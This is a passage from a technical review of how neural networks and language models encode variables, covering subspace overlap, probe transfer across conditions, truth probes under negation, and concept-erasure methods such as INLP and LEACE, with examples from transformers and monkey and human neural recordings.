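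Shai and colleagues used randomly initialized networks to estimate how much overlap to expect before training. This is a better baseline than random subspaces because it includes any overlap that the architecture and inputs produce by themselves.

### Why this network may have factored its code

Much of the factoring was already present in the token embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. After training, different pairs of the table's principal components separated the tokens by the symbols of different processes. The table had about 12 singular values that were not close to zero. Distinguishing the symbols takes two dimensions for each of the three processes with three symbols and three for each of the two processes with four, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

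The output layer may be another reason the last layer has an additive code. It exponentiates a score for each token to obtain probabilities, so adding terms in a score multiplies factors in the probability. Because the five processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols. The ideal score is therefore a sum of five separate terms, and these scores also vary in at most 12 dimensions. This might explain why the Bloch Walks need more than two dimensions, but it does not explain why the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, since scores can be read from directions that are not orthogonal.

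A second experiment linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the symbol emitted by the one before. A factored code still loses no information here, because the observed tokens reveal all the symbols through which the processes influence one another. The activations again shrank to 10 dimensions. The vary-one analysis no longer works, because changing one process also changes those after it. For such cases, Shai and colleagues propose comparing the subspaces spanned by the regression weights, without the covariance correction. A low overlap would then show that the decoders use nearly separate subspaces, but the encoding directions might still overlap.

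### Training on noisy tokens

In both experiments, a factored code loses no useful information. Shai and colleagues then made factoring lose useful information by giving each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one, and they varied ε from 0 to 0.5.

This noise links the network's estimates of the processes. If the network assigned a very low probability to the first process's symbol, the whole token is more likely to be noise, so its other four symbols are also weaker evidence. A perfect predictor has to track these dependencies, which a factored code cannot represent.

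At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With ε up to 0.05, they stayed close to 10. With more noise, they later spread into additional dimensions as the predictions improved, but even at ε = 0.5 the distribution of variance remained closer to a factored code's than to a joint code's.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factored codes. The order of events fits this, but the model may also learn each process separately before learning the connections between them simply because the first step probably brings most of the improvement in prediction. The dimension count could also miss these connections, because directions that together hold less than 5% of the variance could store them without changing the count. The results for noisy tokens do not include overlaps between subspaces.

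Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single activation forward, gave a less clear-cut result on the same five independent processes. Linear regression recovered all five processes in every network. In a simple recurrent network with 32 numbers per activation, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, but in one with 64 it took about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, spread their variance over more dimensions even at 32. A simple recurrent network with 256 numbers, enough for the joint code, still came closer to the factored prediction. The bias towards few dimensions therefore isn't unique to transformers, though it seems weaker in recurrent networks.

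It's hard to say how much of this carries over to language. In the artificial data, the processes are known and independent, every combination of symbols has its own token, and the vocabulary has 432 entries. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, made little difference. But natural text doesn't come with a list of its underlying variables, and many that researchers label, such as tense and aspect, interact. Shai and colleagues argue that large models face even more pressure to factor, because a joint code for thousands of variables could never fit. That argument rules out a full joint code, but not slanted directions, superposition or joint codes for small groups of variables.

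### Arithmetic in pretrained language models

A study of arithmetic found much more overlap between subspaces. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave two-digit additions and multiplications to three pretrained models, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They took activations at the equals sign and kept only problems that the model solved correctly. They looked for 108 concepts, including digits, carries and intermediate products, at five layers of each model, for a total of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept.

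Of these combinations, 1,445 (89%) counted as decodable. Most of the rest had too few examples to test, and only 20 failed. "Decodable" has a weaker meaning here than is usual in probing research. Kumar and colleagues computed the mean activation for each value of a concept and checked whether these means differed by more than they would with shuffled labels. With thousands of problems, even a small difference passes this test, and the test does not measure accuracy on held-out problems.

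The directions in which the means differ form the concept's subspace, which typically had nine dimensions. Because the subspace is computed from means and not from probe weights, it describes how the concept is encoded and needs no covariance correction. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs had subspaces closer than expected by chance.

That figure is weaker evidence of entanglement than it sounds, because the criterion is easy to meet. It uses only the smallest principal angle, which must be at least 10 degrees below a value that would already be low for random subspaces of the same size. For two nine-dimensional subspaces in these models' 4,096 dimensions, the cutoff is roughly 74 degrees. A pair with one angle of 74 degrees and eight right angles would count as aligned, even though its subspace overlap would be less than 0.01.

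Many concepts also have to share directions because of how arithmetic works. In 23 × 17 = 391, multiplying the units digits gives 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry. The only units products that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the mean activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the means for those three products. The subspace for the last digit therefore lies inside the subspace for the units product, and the overlap is 1 however the model arranges its activations. A fairer test of the model would use pairs that vary independently, such as the units digits of the two numbers being added.

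Kumar and colleagues ran a further test to account for dependence between concepts. For 46 of the concepts, they listed in advance the related concepts that could produce the same geometry. They fitted curves such as helices to the activations, projected out the related concepts' subspaces, and fitted the curves again. They called the shape "owned" by the concept if the curve's advantage over a simple smooth trend grew, and "inherited" otherwise.

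Only 253 of 1,330 verdicts, or 19%, were "owned". None of the 217 verdicts for the answer's digits and the carries were "owned", as expected, since other concepts determine these quantities. For the digits of the original numbers, the sums of columns and similar quantities, 23% were. Whether a shape was owned or inherited did not predict whether the model relied on it. Replacing the activation's component along the shape's directions with its average noticeably changed the score of the right answer in 41% of owned cases and 42% of inherited ones.

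The contrast with the five-process transformer is smaller than the numbers suggest, because Shai and colleagues measured average overlap between independent variables, while Kumar and colleagues counted pairs of variables whose subspaces come close in at least one direction, and many of those pairs depend on each other. The arithmetic results show that a concept's decodable subspace often belongs partly to other concepts, but not that pretrained models fail to separate independent variables.

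### Safety subspaces in weights and activations

Some methods for keeping language models safe are based on the assumption that safety has its own subspace, which a developer could protect while fine-tuning the model on a new task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models, first in the models' weights and then in their activations. Only the activation results concern what a probe reads.

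For the weights, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates, the changes that a stage of training makes to each weight matrix. One update came from the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Others came from fine-tuning on maths problems or on harmful answers. They took the main directions of each update and computed subspace overlap with the same measure as Shai and colleagues, using random subspaces as the baseline.

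All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most, except in models with training aimed only at safety, where the maths and safety updates did. If safety had its own directions, the safety and harmful updates should overlap most, because both act on safety, in opposite ways.

Ponkshe and colleagues also projected later updates onto the main directions of the safety update. This preserved more of an update's effect than projecting onto random directions, whether the effect was better maths or more harmful answers. They conclude that these are simply directions in which any change to the weights has a large effect.

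The effects were not always this even. In Llama-2 7B, projecting onto the top quarter of the directions kept 36% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 10% for randomly chosen directions from the same update. For maths, the figures were about 40% and 30%. But when an update was trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, removing the main safety directions reduced maths accuracy as well as harmfulness, so the removal was not selective.

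To compare activations, Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three collections, one of maths problems and two of harmful or toxic text. They found the main directions of the activations for each collection and measured how much the subspaces spanned by those directions overlap. Again, all pairs overlapped more than random subspaces. The two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. The researchers take this as evidence that no linear subspace is specific to safety.

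The weight results make it doubtful that a developer can protect safety by shielding a few directions of an update. The activation result supports a much narrower conclusion than the paper draws, because it compares groups of inputs instead of variables. Suppose that in SEPARATE, z₁ is −1 for harmful prompts and +1 for harmless ones, so only z₂ varies within each group. The overlap between the groups is then 1 with centring, because both vary along the same line, and also 1 without it, because each spans the whole plane. Yet z₁ has its own direction, orthogonal to that of z₂, and a probe separates the groups perfectly.

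A vary-one analysis would instead compare matched prompts that differ only in whether the request is harmful, such as a question about how to pick a lock and one about how to paint it. A researcher could estimate the harmfulness subspace from the differences between their activations, then measure its overlap with the subspaces for topic, length or difficulty.

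## Testing whether a readout survives changes in other variables

A variable's subspace contains the directions in which the variable moves the activation, but it does not show whether that movement is the same in every condition. If the movement is the same, a researcher could train a probe for harmfulness on questions about locks and then use it on questions about medicine. The direct test is to leave some conditions out of the training data and test the probe on them. Ordinary held-out testing is easier to pass because the inputs are new but every condition also appears in training.

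### Training at one value and testing at another

For the invented codes, we can train a classifier for z₁ on activations with z₂ = +1 and test it on those with z₂ = −1. Suppose its boundary lies halfway between the two training classes, at right angles to the line joining them.

In SEPARATE, the classifier's boundary is where the first coordinate is 0, which also works when z₂ is −1. In JOINT, the classifier's weights are (1, 0, −1, 0). Both test activations are 0 in the first and third positions, so they land exactly on the boundary and the classifier does no better than chance.

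In SLANTED, the training activations are (1.87, 0.5) and (−0.13, 0.5), so the boundary is where the first coordinate is 0.87. When z₂ changes to −1, both activations move 1.73 to the left. The one with z₁ = +1 is now at (0.13, −0.5), on the wrong side of the boundary, and accuracy falls to 50%. The exact decoder, (1, −1.73), works in both conditions, but the classifier cannot find it because z₂ never varies in the training data, so the direction to cancel can't be determined from that data.

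Subtracting each condition's mean activation before training and testing removes the shift. SLANTED then transfers perfectly, while JOINT stays at chance:

| Code | Parallelism score | Transfer accuracy | Transfer accuracy after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPARATE | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| SLANTED | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| JOINT | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Perfect transfer is not proof of orthogonal directions. For codes like SLANTED without noise, the uncentred classifier still works whenever

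|a₁| > 2|a₂| |cos θ|

If the two directions are equally long, the readout survives changes in z₂ at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. If z₂ has only a small effect on the activation, the angle hardly matters.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, named this kind of accuracy cross-condition generalization performance. They call a variable "abstract" if it transfers better than it would with the conditions at random positions. Their experiment had three yes/no variables and therefore eight conditions, which one can split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each split, the procedure is:

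1. Choose three conditions from each group and train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart.
2. Test the classifier on the two conditions left out, one from each group.
3. Repeat for all 16 choices of left-out conditions and average the accuracies.

The test is harder when the classifier is trained on fewer conditions. With three conditions per group, the other variables vary during training, so the classifier can learn to cancel some of their effects. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, use a stricter version, in which they train the classifier at only one setting of all the other variables and test it at every other setting.

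### Comparing the directions themselves

The parallelism score measures how similar a variable's encoding directions are in different conditions. With two variables, one computes the difference between the mean activations for z₁ = +1 and z₁ = −1 at each value of z₂, then the cosine between the two differences. Eight conditions, split into two groups of four, give four differences and six cosines to average. Bernardi and colleagues tried all 24 ways of pairing conditions across the groups and kept the highest average, because they did not assume they knew which conditions correspond.

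The earlier formula for the average activation, c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂, shows what the score responds to. The encoding direction for z₁ is c₁ + c₁₂ when z₂ is +1 and c₁ − c₁₂ when z₂ is −1. If c₁ and c₁₂ are perpendicular, the cosine between the two is

(|c₁|² − |c₁₂|²) / (|c₁|² + |c₁₂|²)

The parallelism score is 0 for JOINT and 0.6 if the product term is half as long as c₁. It doesn't depend on c₂, so it is the same for SLANTED and SEPARATE. Uncentred transfer does depend on c₂, because c₂ moves the activations across the boundary.

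Which score to use therefore depends on the claim. The parallelism score is needed to show that tense has the same encoding direction in every aspect. If the goal is to train a detector on one kind of text and run it on another, the right measure is transfer accuracy without centring, since users of the detector may not know which condition an input belongs to.

Centring can also introduce errors if one class is more common than the other in the new condition. If z₁ is +1 in 90% of the new inputs, centring SEPARATE leaves those activations only 0.2 from the boundary instead of 1. When transfer fails, comparing raw accuracy, centred accuracy and parallelism helps find the cause. For object positions in DINOv3, for example, a change of scale caused part of the failure to transfer between drawing styles.

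Bernardi and colleagues mention two more ways parallel directions can fail to transfer. The test conditions may lie much closer together than the training conditions, or noise may tilt the classifier's weights away from the line between the class means. The parallelism score uses only the means, so it doesn't detect either problem.

### What to compare the scores with

A transfer accuracy of 60% could be due to chance. With only eight conditions, some groupings would transfer fairly well and others would score well below 50%, even if the conditions' positions in activation space were random.

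Bernardi and colleagues built two null distributions. The first shuffles the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, which destroys nearly all the structure. The second moves each condition's cloud of trials to a random position, keeping the total variance between conditions the same, and reorders the neurons within each cloud so that the noise keeps its shape. This second null is closer to the question because variables usually remain decodable, but their encoding directions are unrelated. Bernardi and colleagues used the second null for transfer accuracy and the first for the parallelism score, choosing whichever gave the wider spread for each measure.

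The average can also fall below chance for a systematic reason. In SEPARATE, a classifier trained at z₂ = +1 to detect whether z₁ and z₂ are equal learns z₁ instead, so it is wrong on every activation with z₂ = −1.

### Context in the monkey brain

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey held down a button, saw one of four familiar images, and had to either release the button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action reversed for all four images without warning. The current set of rules, called the "context", was a hidden variable. The monkeys seem to have inferred it, because after encountering the new rule for one image, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under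 the new rules.

The eight conditions combined context, reward and action. Just before neurons could respond to the next image, linear classifiers could decode nearly all 35 groupings of the previous trial's conditions, but very few groupings transferred. Context and reward transferred in all three areas. The action transferred in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although it could still be decoded there.

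The contrast is clearest for context. In the anterior cingulate before the image appeared, classifiers decoded context with about 90% accuracy and transferred with about 80% accuracy. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, decoding was again about 90% accurate, but transfer was at chance. Decoding accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

Transfer accuracy for context was lower before trials on which the monkeys made a mistake, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 7 points in the hippocampus and by 6 and 5 in the frontal areas. Bernardi and colleagues report that decoding accuracy was not significantly related to mistakes, but its standard deviations were about three times as large as those for transfer accuracy. Because the two drops are nearly the same size in the frontal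 areas, the data do not show that transfer is more closely tied to behaviour than decoding is.

### Inference in the human hippocampus

Courellis (2025) describes a similar experiment, also published as *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), with 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for treatment. The patients pressed left or right for each of four images, and all the correct answers swapped every 15 to 32 trials. In some sessions, patients made one error after a swap and then inferred the new answers, responding correctly to the next image they had not yet seen under the new rules. In other sessions, they had to relearn the images one by one. The study could therefore compare sessions with and without inference, using 494 hippocampal neurons pooled across patients.

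For pairs of images, classifiers decoded context with 67% accuracy in sessions with inference and 63% in sessions without, which was not a statistically significant difference. But a context classifier trained on one image transferred to the other only in sessions with inference. The encoding directions for context were also more parallel in those sessions. Decoding accuracy for image identity barely differed between the two kinds of session (76% against 73%), but image identity transferred better between contexts in sessions with inference. In the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, image identity transferred well in both kinds of session, and the context code did not show these changes.

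Transfer is less clearly separate from decoding when all eight conditions are analyzed together. In that analysis, context could not be decoded from the hippocampus without inference, but became both decodable and transferable when inference was present.

The researchers explained the hidden rule to the patients between the first and second sessions, in a break that lasted four minutes on average. Five patients who had not used inference before began to do so, and a transferable context code appeared in their hippocampus (p = 0.047). Four others did not change their behaviour and showed no context code. Hearing the rule is therefore probably not enough to produce the code, although the groups are very small. In three patients who had used inference from the start, context transfer was not significant in either session, although the parallelism score was.

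### The same task given to language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned the task into text. Each line contains a made-up word such as "baf", the answer "left" or "right", and a reward. The model has to predict the next answer from all the lines before it. They tested 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The base models showed inference in 16% of their sessions, and the share rose with model size.

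To see whether the context code transferred between words, Zeng and Wang compared pairs of words, using activations from just before the answer:

| Context, across pairs of words | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Transfer accuracy | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |

They interpret this as a selective change in geometry, not just as context becoming easier to decode. The numbers only partly support this interpretation. Transfer was already within 4 points of decoding in sessions without inference, so most of the improvement in transfer came with an improvement in decoding. In the higher layers, decoding rose by 18 points and transfer by 16. Nothing here clearly matches the hippocampal result for image pairs, where transfer improved while decoding stayed roughly level.

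The parallelism scores are also modest. If the activation shifts for two words are equally long, a cosine of 0.41 means that about 70% of their squared length is common to both, and a cosine of 0.50 means that 75% is. Larger models also use inference more often, so the two groups of sessions differ in model size as well as in behaviour. The statistical test did not remove this difference because it shuffled sessions across all models. Comparing sessions within each model would remove it.

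Two training experiments provide better evidence of a link between inference and parallel encoding directions. Zeng and Wang first trained the models to predict the answers and rewards in new sequences of the task, using different made-up words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 76%, transfer accuracy for context from 0.59 to 0.67, and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64. They then trained the base models only to make the encoding directions for context, answer and reward parallel, not to predict text. This raised the share of sessions with inference to 43%. It worked when applied to the middle or higher layers but had little effect in the lower ones.

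The second experiment suggests that parallel directions help. However, computing the training objective requires each trial's true context and correct answer, so the models received information about the task along with the geometric constraint. A control that used the same labels without rewarding parallel directions would separate the effect of that information from the effect of the constraint.

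### Truth probes and the word "not"

Failed transfer is a practical problem for probes trained to tell true statements from false ones in order to detect when a language model is lying. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that such probes could fail on statements containing "not" when the training statements did not contain it. Marks's truth probes transferred well between "Alice" and "Bob" but had a milder form of the same weakness.

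Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product tp is +1 when the statement is true with any "not" removed. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its product is +1 because Paris is in France. Training a probe only on affirmative statements can't separate t from tp, because the two are equal on all of them.

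Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found both signals in several models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They described a two-dimensional subspace with one direction that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements (c₁ in the notation used here) and another that reverses under negation (c₁₂). A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore runs the risk that Marks raised about training data. If the two vectors are perpendicular and c₁₂ is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false.

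Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the ambiguity, because tp no longer predicts t. Bürger and colleagues trained a detector on both kinds, and it was 94% accurate both on simple factual statements and on lies in more realistic scenarios. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have a more consistent one, particularly under negation. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from the models and not only from the training data. Adding negated statements also deals with only one product term, tp. If every training statement is a short encyclopedic sentence, the probe may still rely on a direction that changes in conversation.

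### When training should produce a transferable code

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* that a network which performs enough tasks on the same hidden variables must encode them in a linearly readable form. In their setting, D numbers describe the true state of the world, and the network receives a series of noisy observations of them, distorted by some fixed function. Each task is a yes/no question about which side of a flat boundary the true state lies on. The theorem assumes that the network gives the correct probability for every answer and that the boundaries face in enough different directions to span all D dimensions, which requires at least D tasks.

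The proof works because a probability reveals a distance. Suppose that, after averaging the observations, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network gives a probability of 84% that the state lies beyond a boundary, then its best estimate is one standard deviation, or 0.1, beyond it. Distances to D suitable boundaries fix the position, much as distances to known landmarks would. In symbols, the estimate after t observations is

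μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ((σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(ŷ) + b)

where the rows of C are the directions the boundaries face, b holds their offsets, ŷ the network's probabilities, σ the noise in one observation, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Output functions such as the sigmoid have nearly the same shape as Φ, so Φ⁻¹ roughly cancels them and leaves a linear function of the scores from which the network computes its answers. Noise is essential. Without it, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would reveal only the side of the boundary.

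Vafidis and colleagues tested whether a readout survives such changes in recurrent networks and small GPT-2-style transformers. For two hidden variables, they trained a linear regression on three of the four quadrants of possible states and tested it on the fourth. In the recurrent networks, the median R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the regression was trained on all four quadrants. With more hidden variables, transfer was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many tasks as variables. More noise during training also improved transfer.

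This is strong evidence that the hidden variables have a linear code, but weaker evidence that their encoding directions are orthogonal. Three quadrants are enough to determine both directions, so least squares would find the exact decoders and transfer just as well if the directions were not orthogonal. Vafidis and colleagues measured the angles between decoders, not between encoding directions. Those angles approached 90 degrees in recurrent networks trained on many tasks and in transformers trained on only as many tasks as there were variables. The theorem guarantees orthogonality in the task scores when there are many random tasks, but a hidden layer could arrange the same information differently.

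In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) start from the requirement that classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts should work on the rest, and should give stable answers whichever suitable combinations are in the training set. They conclude that, under standard training, the activation must be a sum of one part per concept, and that the changes one concept produces in the activation must be orthogonal to those another produces. SLANTED shows why the second condition matters, since its boundary moves when z₂ changes. They found this structure only in part in CLIP and other image models, and models with more of it generalized better to new combinations.

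Whether orthogonality is required depends on how the readout is trained. A classifier that maximizes the distance to the nearest training examples fails on SLANTED even when trained on three of the four combinations, whereas least squares gets the fourth one right. The requirement is convincing for readouts that maximize this distance, which ordinary classifier training tends to produce.

A network's activation function also affects how well a readout transfers. Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes. The trained classes were easy to decode from both tanh and ReLU networks. The tanh networks developed high parallelism and transfer for these classes, while the ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' original arrangement, which made other groupings of the clusters easier to decode. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for some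 inputs, and those inputs then have no effect on its weights, so different neurons specialize in different clusters.

### The advantage of mixing variables

A factored code restricts what a linear readout can compute. If three yes/no variables have orthogonal directions, their eight combinations form the corners of a box. There are 35 ways to divide these corners into two groups of four. A linear readout can produce all 35 from a joint code, but only 7 from the factored code. Three of the 7 separate the corners by the value of one variable, and the other four separate them by a majority vote among the three variables or their opposites.

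Bernardi and colleagues measure this flexibility by the average decoding accuracy over all the even splits, which they call shattering dimensionality. Before the image appeared, it was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three brain areas. It was always lower in simulated box-shaped codes adjusted to have the same transfer accuracy for context, reward and action. The monkeys' neurons therefore did not have a purely factored code, even when all three variables transferred.

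The two properties are compatible because a classifier can transfer accurately despite a moderate product term. Suppose c₁, c₂ and c₁₂ are perpendicular, c₁ and c₂ have length 1, and c₁₂ has length 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 in every direction, a classifier for z₁ trained at z₂ = +1 is 99% accurate at z₂ = −1, and a linear readout of whether z₁ and z₂ are equal is 95% accurate.

Bernardi and colleagues found the same combination in a network they trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. All 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four were decodable from its second hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 0.96, but only the decoders for the two trained divisions transferred better than the null.

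Single neurons can respond to several variables even when a readout transfers, because a rotation of the activations can mix variables within neurons without affecting transfer. The hidden units in Vafidis and colleagues' networks responded to both variables. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixing, in recordings from people chasing prey in a video game. Hippocampal neurons combined the positions of the player, the prey and the predator with the direction of gaze. A search for neurons that each respond to only one variable would miss such codes.

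The monkeys' task shows why a brain area might temporarily lose transfer. The same image calls for opposite actions in the two contexts, so no linear readout can compute the correct action from a code that keeps image and context fully separate. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the two have to mix when the monkey decides, which would explain why the readout of context stopped transferring in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex once the image appeared. The decision happened too quickly for them to measure the code at that moment.

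## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can stay accurate in every condition even if no later layer uses the variable. To test for use, researchers edit the activation, run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes. The most common edit is erasure, which changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer recover the variable.

### Removing grammar from BERT

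Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical properties BERT needs when it predicts words. They erased each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project every activation onto the directions at right angles to the classifier's weights, so that the classifier's output no longer varies.
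3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until its accuracy is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

They then passed the edited activations to the rest of the network and measured how often it predicted the right word.

Almost any large edit harms a network, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as removing the property, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses it. The second gives back the correct labels as extra inputs and retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

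The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, with the words visible in the input. Before any edit, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
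| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Phrase starts | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Phrase ends | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT's activations with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would achieve, but erasing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. This result applies only to the last layer, which feeds directly into the word-prediction layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, its accuracy fell somewhat.

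The result for dependency relations is hard to interpret. INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions lowered accuracy almost as much. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%, compared with at least 92% for every other property, so the erasure must have removed other information too.

### Four ways to erase z₁ from SLANTED

SLANTED shows how erasing one variable can damage another. Its probe for z₁ has the weights (1, −1.73). Projecting out this direction moves every activation onto the line along a₂ and leaves a single number:

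0.87z₁ + z₂

The original probe now gives the same output for every input, but a refitted probe still recovers z₁ with an R² of 0.75/(0.75 + 1), or 0.43. INLP would therefore run a second round and remove the remaining line too, which leaves nothing of the activation and erases z₂ along with z₁.

A better choice is to remove the direction of the covariance between the activation and z₁. On balanced data, this is the encoding direction, a₁. The activation becomes (0, 0.5z₂), from which no linear probe can recover z₁. However, z₂ now contributes only a quarter of its original variance, because most of a₂ lay along a₁. Mean Projection removes directions of this kind, using the differences between class means.

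*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which avoids this loss. The paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently when the activation has zero covariance with the labels. Many linear edits achieve this. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance:

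r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄)

Here W whitens the activations, P projects onto the whitened covariance directions, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a single variable, the formula amounts to reading the variable with the decoder and subtracting it along the encoding direction. In SLANTED, it subtracts z₁a₁ and leaves z₂a₂ unchanged.

| Erasure | What remains | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | Variance due to z₂ |
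|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, once | (0.87z₁ + z₂)a₂ | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1 |
| INLP, until z₁ is gone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance direction | (0, 0.5z₂) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| LEACE | z₂a₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the network's output depends only on z₂, which a later layer reads with the exact decoder, (0, 2). INLP destroys the output, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses z₁. Removing the probe direction once is also misleading, because it mixes z₁ into the readout of z₂. When the two variables have opposite signs, the readout shrinks from 1 to 0.13, so a little noise would cause errors.

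Removing the covariance direction does not affect this decoder. But a later layer that reads along a₂ would receive only a quarter of the z₂ signal, so a change in behaviour could still come from weakening z₂.

The random-direction control can't detect any of this. If SLANTED occupied two dimensions of a 768-dimensional layer, removing two random directions would have almost no effect, so the damage from INLP would look specific to z₁. Restoring the z₁ labels is a more useful control here because it does not restore z₂.

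Even LEACE cannot separate variables that are correlated in the data. If z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.5, erasing z₁ leaves (z₂ − 0.5z₁)a₂, and the R² for z₂ falls to 0.75. No complete erasure of z₁ can leave z₂ intact, because z₂ helps predict z₁. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE so that the activation keeps its covariance with a variable needed for the task. Fitting the erasure on balanced data avoids the problem if such data exist.

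Linear erasure can also leave a variable recoverable by nonlinear computation, as JOINT shows. LEACE changes JOINT's activation from ½(1, z₁, z₂, z₁z₂) to ½(1, 0, z₂, z₁z₂). Linear probes for z₁ now fail, but multiplying the last two terms recovers z₁ exactly. Later layers are nonlinear and could do the same, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erased activations with nonlinear predictors.

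### More precise erasure, smaller effects

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. INLP needed hundreds of projections for each property, while the other two needed only one per label, or between 12 and 45. Each cell gives word accuracy after erasure, then after removing as many random directions:

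| Method | Dependency relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 9% / 5% | 15% / 5% | 73% / 90% |
| Mean Projection | 79% / 94% | 65% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| LEACE | 87% / 94% | 71% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so those two results don't show whether BERT uses the properties. Mean Projection and LEACE give clearer evidence that BERT uses all three, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing detailed parts of speech with LEACE causes a drop of about 23 points, rather than the roughly 80 that INLP suggests. LEACE also does less damage than Mean Projection in every column, as expected if other variables have directions that overlap with the erased ones.

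The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased information about broad parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time. Erasing with INLP had the largest effect at layer 6, while erasing with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11.

The same paper then erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models, fitting each layer's erasure after applying the earlier ones. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

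Some of the damage from LEACE probably has causes other than removing part-of-speech information. In Pythia 6.9B the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, but a predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66. Removing parts of speech doesn't force a model to do worse than a predictor that ignores context, so the later layers must also have processed the edited activations badly.

### Why removing a direction may change nothing

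Suppose a layer stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the later layers read the second copy, the output does not change, even though the network depends entirely on y.

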